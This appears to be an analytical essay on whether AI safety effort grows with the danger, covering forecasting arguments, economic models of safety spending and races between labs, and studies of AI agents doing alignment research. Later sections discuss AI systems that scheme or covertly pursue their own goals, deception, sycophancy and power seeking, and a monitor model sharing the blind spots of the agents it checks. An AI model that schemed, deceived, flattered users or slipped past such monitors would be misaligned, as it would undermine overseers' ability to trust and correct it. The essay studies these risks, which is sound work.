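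Ord's plan is to recruit and train researchers early so that many are well prepared later, rather than simply expect others to respond. A forecaster who cites the field's future growth as a reason not to build it now may be removing one of the causes of that growth. The dedicated organisations fit Ord's account fairly well, since founders and donors set up many of them before AI had done much visible harm. The much larger growth in safety papers from outside those organisations fits less well, unless the early work also helped to make the subject respectable.

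Cotton-Barratt, who was also at the Institute, thought Ord's conclusion neglected uncertainty about when AI would arrive. If it arrived within 20 years, only people already in a position to help could do much, and recruiting might not produce results in time. If it arrived in the five decades after that, many more people would have a chance to contribute, so an extra year of work would add less because of diminishing returns.

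He compared the value of work aimed at the two cases in a simple formula. Let S be the safety problem if AI comes soon and L the problem if it comes later. Then p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive:

- value of work on S / value of work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Researchers at the Institute estimated each ratio. Multiplying their median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable, even though they considered that case much less likely. Their estimates varied widely. Those for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would change the result from about 0.5 to 10 if the other medians stayed the same.

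Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work tomorrow and effort on both cases grows exponentially. In that model, the value of more work depends on how much each problem has already received, not on the date, which made work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and weakly favoured more work on the early case.

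The median of 10 for r(L)/r(S) means that these researchers expected the safety problem to receive ten times as much work if AI came late as if it came soon. Responsive effort is therefore weakest when AI arrives early, which is also when AI is most dangerous because people have had less time to understand it. A forecaster therefore can't apply an average amount of future effort to every possible date. Suppose AI is equally likely to come early or late, and the response removes 20% of the risk in the early case and 80% in the late one. If the frozen-effort risk is 40% early and 10% late, the true average risk is 17%. Applying the average response of 50% to both cases gives 12.5%.

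Some forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have also moved earlier since these papers appeared. Ord relied on a survey whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which was then more than 25 years away. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come after the next 20 years than during them. By 2022, some people in the field were taking timelines of under ten years seriously, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued that donors should probably be spending more right away.

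Ord's decade of preparation is over, and the investigations of the Hugging Face attack came close to the failure analysis Hanson described. Both arguments for waiting now favour direct research. The remaining dispute is whether that research requires a long sequence of steps, the consideration Ord was least sure of. If it does, researchers who waited for a concrete design may have waited too long.

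Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that waiting makes safety harder to achieve in any case. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that developers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. They also point to the internet, whose designers paid little attention to security in the early protocols, which people have been repairing at great expense ever since. Hanson could accept the 75% figure, because engineers early in a project usually have a rough design to discuss. The internet is a better example for his opponents, since its designers had a concrete system and still didn't foresee how people would abuse it.

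Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrow the economist Milton Friedman's observation that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already "lying around". That is a good reason to do some research before a crisis, even if most of it goes unused.

### The ten-year rule

Paul Christiano gave a reason to think the research might not take very long. According to Shah's summary, he believes that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. A clean problem is one that researchers can state exactly enough for everyone to recognise a solution.

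Christiano told AI Impacts that if you made up algorithm problems at random, many would be impossible, many of the others would take a year, and many of the rest would take "10 or a hundred years of effort". The written summary of the interview leaves out the ten and gives 100 years. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a decade, although Christiano did say that few clean problems still look really hard after society has worked on them for ten years. His exception was factoring, or breaking a large number into primes, where researchers have made many small improvements without a complete solution.

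The rule is mainly a reason not to despair. Many technical problems look hopeless until somebody solves them, so the lack of a solution in 2019 was only weak evidence that none existed.

Shah agreed with the rule but doubted that it applied to alignment. Nobody has formally stated the alignment problem without relying on intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something", so he thought the problem was messier and might take longer to solve. For example, a team can't prove that a system is trying to do what people want without a precise definition of "trying".

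Christiano thought that if alignment proved really hard, the most likely explanation was that all its clean versions were impossible. The messy problem that remained would then be less likely to be impossible and more likely to be a long list of tasks. A late surge of effort would help more with such a list than with a clean problem, because people could divide the tasks among themselves. Messiness adds to the total work, but not necessarily to the part that must be done in sequence.

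Soares fears that nobody yet knows enough to write the list. Until someone does, new recruits will tend to choose problems they can already state and measure, as the mix of topics in recent safety papers suggests they have done. They may make rapid progress on those problems while the missing concepts take as long as ever to find. More people would still improve the odds of finding the right concepts, because they can try more ideas at once, but each idea may need years of work before anyone can tell whether it is any good.

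### Safety work that also advances capability

Safety research can also make the danger arrive sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. A researcher can improve a model's result on a safety test with a method that affects only that result, or by making the model better at nearly everything. The second approach produces a model that makes fewer mistakes but can do more harm.

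Making a model more truthful can improve both safety and capability. A model becomes more truthful if it knows more facts, if it judges better how sure to be, or if it stops saying things it believes to be false. The first is a gain in capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They also warn that training a model on people's preferences, which is meant to teach it human values, can make it more useful in general because users prefer smarter models. OpenAI used preference training in ChatGPT, which it released a few months after their paper and which led to much of the later investment in AI.

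Improving capabilities can also improve safety. For example, training models on large amounts of data before teaching them a particular task made them both more accurate and more robust. A forecaster shouldn't credit such safety gains to safety effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report how a new method affects both safety and general ability, and to show that safety improved by more than it would have anyway. They call this improving the balance between safety and capabilities.

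They tested the idea on anomaly detection, in which a system notices that an input is unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers were generally better at it, but some methods improved detection without making the classifier much more accurate. So safety can improve without much gain in capability, at least on this task. This is harder to see in a chatbot that follows instructions, because doing what the user wants is both part of alignment and what customers pay for.

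Soares rejects most research that helps both alignment and capability, even when it helps alignment more. In his example, alignment requires 25 years of sequential work and 900 years of divisible work, and human-level AI is 26 years away. A project that completes all the divisible work but brings AI forward by two years is a disaster, because it leaves only 24 years for the sequential work.

His conclusion depends on how much the project changes the date. One reader of the post noted that almost everything affects AI timelines a little, and that other effects, such as changing the attitudes of the people who build AI, may be far larger. Another asked whether building AI also involves long sequences of steps that must be done in order. If it does, and the safety project speeds up only work that capability researchers could have divided among themselves anyway, the project barely changes the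 date. Hendrycks and Mazeika tell safety researchers that they needn't advance capability, because the rest of the field will do so. That is a fair reason to leave such work to others, but it also suggests that one safety team usually speeds up progress only a little.

Safety and capabilities work are hard to separate, which affects any measure of safety effort. Anthropic chose not to count work that benefits both equally as safety work. A company that did count it could report a larger share of safety work without changing its research.

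Tools that help people work in parallel raise the same problem. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power effectively. Safety researchers could use such a tool to speed up work that can be divided, but capability researchers can use it too, and they have far more of Anthropic's computing power.

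## Economic models of safety effort

Economists who model safety effort have to specify what makes people spend more on safety and what stops them. Their models differ mainly in who makes the decisions. In some, people spend more simply because they have grown richer. In others, companies gain so much from being first that extra safety work achieves less than it should.

### Richer people buy more safety

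*Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), a draft Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, examines whether economic growth makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. New technology can create dangers, but growth also makes people richer. Richer people gain less from each extra dollar of consumption and have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they give up more consumption for safety. On moderate assumptions, risk first rises with growth and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

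In the draft's simulations, nearly all workers and scientists eventually work on safety. A reader noticed that the fraction producing consumer goods shrinks towards zero, and Aschenbrenner confirmed it. People still consume more each year because the technology for making consumer goods improves fast enough to compensate.

Phil Trammell, who had supervised the project, later built a simpler model with him. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard, meaning the probability of catastrophe per year if none has happened yet, as:

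- δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the hazard, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its scale.
- A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume.
- x is the fraction of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection.
- α is how strongly the hazard rises with technology if x stays the same.
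- β is how strongly the hazard falls when people lower x.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead consume the same amount as before, x halves and the hazard falls to half its original level. They could also consume 41% more than before and leave the hazard unchanged. Growth therefore lets people reduce the hazard without consuming less.

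Whether society puts enough into safety depends on several conditions. First, β must exceed α. Otherwise society could reduce the hazard only by consuming less and less, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They also assume that β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before.

A third condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, so at γ = 1 it halves. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, its sum over the whole future is finite, and civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely. At γ = 1, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero,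 which also makes a catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

Even when all these conditions hold, the response is slow. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2% a year. People give up nothing for safety until about 2049. The simulated hazard is about 0.1% a year now and rises until that date. After that, the formulas imply a long-run decline of about 0.4% a year, which would halve the hazard in about 170 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

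Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the century without any sacrifice for safety is unappealing. It occurs because the first dollar of safety spending in their formula isn't very effective. A small change to the formula would start the spending earlier without altering the long-run decline. They chose several of the other numbers to make the chart clear, not to describe AI. Faster growth would compress the curve. Still, one reader of the 2019 draft pointed out that faster growth raised the risk of extinction over the first hundred years of its chart. Another replied that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never come.

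The danger may also come from developing a new technology rather than from having it. The hazard then depends on how fast technology advances as well as on its level, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this speed to their formula with an exponent, ζ. The hazard still rises and then falls if β exceeds the sum of α and ζ and technology grows at a steady rate. It is less clear in this case whether faster growth makes people safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add that growth can lower risk indirectly by bringing technological solutions sooner.

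### One planner or many

The model's most important assumption is that a single planner sets x for the whole world. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, objected that this amounts to "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Another reader quoted his objection in a 2020 comment on Aschenbrenner's post.

Shulman tested the reasoning on cases where we know what happened. If a planner acted for everyone, it would spend nothing on nuclear bombs for use in war, so there would be no arsenals. The world would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop Covid-19 quickly. AI safety would have vastly more funding, and as dangerous systems came closer, companies and countries would feel no competitive pressure to take risks that fall on everybody.

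Shulman gave two kinds of reason why the world behaves differently. First, those who pay for safety receive little of the benefit, because even the largest country has only a small fraction of the world's people, and its politicians care more about their careers and terms of office. Second, a country that fears conquest will spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is. He argued that people could have both high consumption and very low risk if they overcame these obstacles, but that higher consumption wouldn't solve the problem otherwise.

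Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula can be adapted to account for who receives the benefit. Suppose ten equal countries each set their own policy and count only the loss to their own citizens. With the numbers from the simulation, safety spending starts roughly 80 years later than it would under the planner, and the hazard peaks at about five times the height, then falls as before. This rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that free-riding alone would delay the response without preventing it.

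Conflict is harder to include in the formula. The only reward for accepting danger there is more consumption, which matters less as people grow richer. A country or company that fears a rival also values staying ahead, and this may not matter any less as wealth grows. If staying ahead becomes more valuable as technology improves, the curve may never turn down.

Aschenbrenner didn't answer Shulman in that discussion. His closest reply is at the end of the 2024 paper, where he and Trammell say that their policy results assume optimal policy. They cite a paper by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if policy is bad, faster growth may reduce risk by less than they found, or may even increase it. But they think policy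 would have to fail severely and for a long time before slowing technology down made people safer overall.

In 2019 Trammell had already suggested comparing a single impatient planner with countries that make separate choices, so he and the critic agree about what the model leaves out. The model gives a good reason to expect safety effort to rise with wealth where one authority bears both the cost and the danger, but AI developers don't work under such an authority.

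### Three labs in a race

In 2016 Shulman, Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom used one of the first formal models of an AI race to show how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race of this kind. Its model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

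Three companies take part, and each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard at every later moment:

- hazard = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

Here h is the danger per month of having a model of the current capability in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and v is the speed of progress. With no knowledge, exp(−S) equals 1 and the company faces the full danger. Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. Gan assumes that knowledge doesn't go out of date, so whatever a company learns early also protects the stronger models it builds later. The stock grows each month by:

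- 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)]

At a safety share of 5%, the bracket equals 1, so a year of research adds about 1.03 to S and cuts the hazard to 36% of what it would have been.

A company that slows down gives its safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it risks losing commercial leadership. In Gan's calibration, a company one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market's main prize, compared with one third if all three are tied. A catastrophe would destroy every company's stake, but each company bears only a third of the risk added by its own speed.

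Gan measures the effect of these incentives by adding up the hazard over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the total by at least 0.083. Companies that chose one pace together to maximise their joint payoff would accept the extra month for a cut of 0.0025, because none of them would lose the prize by waiting. Racing companies therefore finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while companies that coordinate take 69 months and face a chance of about 6%.

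Gan then raises the safety share at all three companies:

| Safety share at every company | Capability research when they race | Catastrophe when they race | Catastrophe when they coordinate their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share fivefold, to 25%, reduces risk by about 21 percentage points, while coordinating the companies' pace reduces it by about 69 without any increase in the safety share. Extra safety work also makes the companies race harder, because delay protects them less when research is less dangerous. If they had raised the safety share to 25% but kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 46% (a calculation not in his paper). The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the risk reduction that the extra safety work would otherwise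 bring.

Better safety methods run into the same problem. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would respond by moving 61% of their computing power into capability research, so the risk would fall only to 66%. One cautious company could not do much either. If it alone slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would slow only a little, and the risk would still be 57%.

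Gan sets the safety shares, so his results don't show whether competition would make companies neglect safety. If a company in his model could choose its share, it would move its customers' computing power into safety, because revenue during the takeoff doesn't count towards its goal. At a 25% safety share, the racing companies put the other 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Real companies depend on customers to pay for the chips, which limits how hard they can race and how much they can spend on safety.

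The model is more useful for estimating *a*, the share of the risk that the wider world removes. If companies respond to safer models by speeding up, a forecaster who estimates the effect of extra safety research by assuming today's pace will continue will overestimate *a*.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls his calibration illustrative, and few of its numbers come from data. The main risk figures are judgements that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made for a worked example.

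| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe under strict safety rules | 40% | AI Futures Project; Gan treats it as the result of a 12-month pause |
| Knowledge gained per month at a 5% safety share | 0.086 | Fitted, so that the pause gives 40% |
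| Learning that needs no dedicated computing power | Half | Assumed |
| Return on dedicated computing power | Square root: four times the share doubles this half of learning | Assumed |
| Shares for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Advantage of a one-year lead | Multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5 | Fitted, so that racing companies choose 50% capability research |

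Gan's model assumes that half of learning needs no dedicated computing power. In a companion paper, Gan gives the example of what a company learns from studying the models it has already released. This assumption makes neglect less dangerous, because a company that spent nothing on safety would still learn at half the normal rate. It also makes extra effort less effective. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by 62%. If all learning required dedicated computing power, with the same square-root return, the increase would be 124%, and at an unchanged pace the risk would fall to about 25% instead of 46%. These figures are again arithmetic on Gan's equations, but they show that the model's low estimate of the benefit from extra effort depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured.

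Gan's results also depend on his assumption of a 75% risk at full speed. When he tries 25% instead, coordination lowers the risk to 3.8%. The gap shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the prize explains less of it. He notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value for the prize reproduces the race he assumes, because companies would already go faster than he assumes just to get their profits sooner. Shah's 10% isn't an estimate for a full-speed takeoff, but it is below that limit, so someone who shares his view of the danger can't assume that Gan's results apply.

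### A constant share of growing computing power

In Gan's formula, learning depends on the safety share, not on the amount of computing power that share represents. Gan lists this assumption among the model's limits. It is a strong assumption, given how fast computing power grows.

Computing power that doubles every six months doubles three times in 18 months. A company that keeps its safety share at 5% therefore has eight times as much computing power for safety at the end as at the beginning. In the baseline, it learns no faster for that. Its knowledge after 18 months is:

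- 0.0861 × 18 = 1.55

The hazard multiplier is exp(−1.55), or about 0.21.

Suppose instead that the dedicated half of learning grows with the square root of computing power. By month 18, that half runs √8, or about 2.8, times as fast as at the start. Its average over the whole period is about 1.76 times the starting rate, so knowledge after 18 months is:

- 0.0861 × 18 × (½ + ½ × 1.76) = 2.14

The multiplier is now exp(−2.14), or about 0.12. At month 18, the hazard is 44% lower than in the baseline, although the company never raised its safety share. Over the whole takeoff, with the pace and the underlying danger unchanged, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 59%. These figures are calculated from Gan's equations, and he doesn't report them as results.

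However, a forecaster can't just subtract those 16 points. Gan sets the danger without safety research so that the full-speed risk comes out at 75%. If he refitted the model with the faster learning, the full-speed risk would still be 75%, but the danger without safety research would be higher. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected safety researchers to have eight times the computing power by the end, their 75% already includes the benefit, and subtracting the 16 points would count it twice.

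Which rule is closer to the truth depends on the kind of research. Learning would depend on the share of computing power spent on safety if most safety experiments had to run on the newest models, and if the computing power each experiment needed rose as fast as computing power in general. A team with eight times the computing power could then run only as many experiments as before. The amount would matter more if researchers can learn from small models or from reading transcripts, since they could run more such studies or explore ideas that previously required too much computing power. Both kinds of research exist, but nobody has measured how much there is of each. Anthropic's spending on computing power grew about as fast in the year to mid-2026 as Gan assumes computing power itself does, so the difference between the two rules may already be large. Gan also holds the safety yield constant,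 though stronger models might raise it by doing some of the research.

The same assumption affects when a company should do safety work. In his companion paper, Gan asks how a regulator should divide one company's computing power between safety and customers, given a limit on how much service customers may lose, and finds that safety should come early. When nothing else restricts the choice, the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should fall by at least 10% a month. Sooner is better because early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come, and because customers get more from the same share of computing later, when the company has more computing power and better models. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, early safety work cuts the risk from 75% to 51%.

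In the growth models, safety's share of resources rises as people become richer. Gan finds the opposite and gives three reasons. First, apart from ordinary discounting, he treats a given amount of customer service as equally important at every date. Second, he assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. Third, he makes learning depend on safety's share of resources, so there is no gain from delaying safety work until computing power is plentiful. If learning grew with the square root of computing power, the third reason for spending early would disappear, but the other two would remain.

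His result is a problem for anyone who expects safety effort to follow visible danger. In the baseline, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Companies that wait until then to increase their safety work have missed 15 months of possible learning.

### What customers pay for

Gan leaves revenue out, but customers can give a company a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. To prevent such mistakes, the agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the supplier for a safer model.

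Competition increases safety spending by the agencies in this model. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so each agency has a reason to invest in safety. Together they generally spend more on it than would maximise the whole industry's profits. Stronger competition can also reduce safety spending, by leaving each agency with less profit to protect.

The supplier may spend too little on safety. Its work helps every agency, but it negotiates fees with each one separately and gets only part of the value. The agencies would pay more as a group, but they have no way to do so. When the supplier invests more, they cut back on their own safety training, but never enough to lower the total.

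A larger market increases safety spending even if no one is alarmed, which supports the idea that effort grows with capability. But that spending can grow more slowly than use. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, the agencies do all the safety training, and doubling the safety data halves the accidents per use. If the market grows fourfold, the agencies double their safety spending, so its share of revenue halves. Each use is then half as likely to cause an accident, but there are four times as many uses, so total accidents double.

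Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies in the model know how much they lose from an accident and can steadily reduce accidents by collecting more data. A company has no such information about a catastrophe that has never happened, and customers won't pay it to prevent one unless the same training also fixes mistakes they can see.

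## Whether AI systems can supply the missing effort

Customers pay for AI systems that write code and run experiments. A developer that sells these systems can also use them for alignment research. AI-assisted alignment could therefore make up for slow growth in the number of human researchers.

### The plan and its conditions

Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, proposed an early version of the plan in 2022. People would align an AI system just capable enough to help with alignment research, then use it to work on aligning the next one, so they wouldn't have to work out how to align a system of any strength themselves. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. It would then run this researcher on a great deal of computing power, which the 20% pledge was partly meant to provide.

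The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether AI systems could supply the missing alignment effort in several 2025 essays, including *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He hoped for a level of capability at which AI systems can contribute a lot to safety but can't yet overpower the people using them.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute describe a recent version of this approach in order to criticise it. Developers begin with an AI system that does research and isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. It works with human researchers to find ways to align its successor. The team then estimates the probability that the successor is scheming. If that probability is low enough, the successor helps the team align the next system. People hand over more of the work each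 time, until AI systems do nearly all of it.

Some of the optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019 already wanted AI systems to handle part of the problem. Shah wanted moderately superhuman systems to deal with much stronger ones, which he expected to find concepts that are alien to us. According to Shah's summary, Christiano wanted only to leave the next generation of AI systems in at least as good a position as people are in now. Those systems would be better informed and more intelligent, and could deal with their own successors.

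For the plan to work, at least four things have to be true:

1. AI systems become able to do useful alignment research before they become too dangerous to use for it.
2. People can tell whether the research is right, perhaps with help from AI systems they have reason to trust.
3. Developers give enough of the AI labour to safety.
4. AI speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up capability research.

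A developer can partly make up for a smaller gain in speed by giving safety a larger share of the labour, and vice versa.

AI labour is the strongest form of responsive effort because its supply grows with capability, even if nobody becomes alarmed. A company builds the agents for commercial reasons and can move them to another project in an afternoon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Moving one in twenty to alignment would add 1,500 agents, more than twice the number of people McAleese counted in technical safety work worldwide. An agent isn't equal to a researcher, but no training programme could add people nearly that fast. Agents that work faster than people could also shorten the steps that have to happen in order, which extra staff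 can't do.

But the other 28,500 agents would still be working, many of them to make the next model stronger. The supply of AI labour can grow even if nobody is alarmed, but someone at the company still has to decide how to divide it. A forecaster who relies on AI labour therefore needs a reason to expect the company to divide it well.

### Research with a score to improve

AI systems can already do some kinds of alignment research well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with close ties to Anthropic, covers ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, power seeking, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model.

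Four other agents first surveyed the existing literature. Each of the five agents then proposed a training method and explained it in writing before seeing any results, so it couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The five agents could read one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

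The score on each test was the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

- fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that behaved well on 40% of a test before training and on 55% afterwards has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests, so a method scored zero if even one test did not improve. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

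The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures, on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the improved models over several turns of conversation.

The agents reduced these failures. In two sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to test parts of their system, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. That is useful progress for two days' work, but the improved model still flattered users a good deal.

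The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. People submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, each person had at most eight hours to think of an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing its score. The agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure and learned from each one. Taking the best of so many attempts also inflates the agents' top score. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it was.

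Chen and colleagues accept that researchers at leading companies might have done better, and they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents find many promising methods, and people refine the best ones. The agents may not need much guidance to find methods, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one.

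An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day, though this excludes the cost of the chips on which the agents trained the small models.

A further experiment comes closer to the plan, which requires a weaker system to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 used some 2,400 training examples to raise the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

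The result is encouraging but narrow. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score covers only the ten chosen failures. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise that score, so the difference elsewhere may be larger than the seven-point gap in the score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks, which is how developers now make their models stronger.

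### Research without one

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model can handle. The researchers gave each question to an agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

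The reviewers rejected both results, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One called the agent's choice of methods "bizarre", and the other complained that it had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

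The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

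Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the weaknesses may shrink quickly. The comparison with Chen's study is still informative because the same model did so well there, after people had decided what counted as misbehaviour and how to measure it. Making those decisions is much of the difficulty in alignment.

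The companies' reports describe a similar boundary. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from less than 1% in February. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, an AI system leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. So a task can count as AI-led even if a person chose it and judged the answer.

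OpenAI wants to go much further and build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A system that could do one kind of research could presumably do much of the other.

For now, AI systems are useful for alignment research and still too weak to overpower humanity, though the attack on Hugging Face showed that they aren't harmless. It is less clear whether they will be able to help with the most important research while they are still that weak. If good scientific judgement comes only with systems strong enough to be dangerous, developers will get plenty of early help with the measurable parts of alignment, but they will have to do the rest themselves or give it to a system they can't yet trust.

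### Checking answers that nobody can score

The plan assumes that people can recognise good alignment research produced by AI systems. OpenAI's alignment team argued in 2022 that judging such research is much easier than producing it. This is plausible for what Leike later called crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing a program, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct. Fuzzy tasks have no such standard, but people may still judge some of them well, as they do when they recognise a bus in a photograph.

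Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for such a correction, because the decisive experiment would be to release a possibly hostile system and see what it did.

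They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, decide what these imply about a stronger system, and combine many such results into one estimate of the danger. Bowkis and colleagues think errors in combining the results could be catastrophic even if every individual paper is sound, because the papers may share an assumption.

Suppose the team begins with a 50% chance that the next system is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has an 80% chance of being right, and provide no evidence if it's wrong. The probability of scheming is then just over 10%, about a hundred times what the team would calculate if it overlooked the shared theory.

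Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one AI model have far more in common, including their training data and training process. Chen's agents could choose any method the rules allowed, yet 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the small model on its own better answers. On power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. For some other failures, the agents switched when a different approach scored better, so this convergence may have been a sensible way to find something that worked. But a thousand agents that converge like this provide far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Opus 4.8 also served as the monitor that approved the agents' code, and it could have had the same blind spots as they did.

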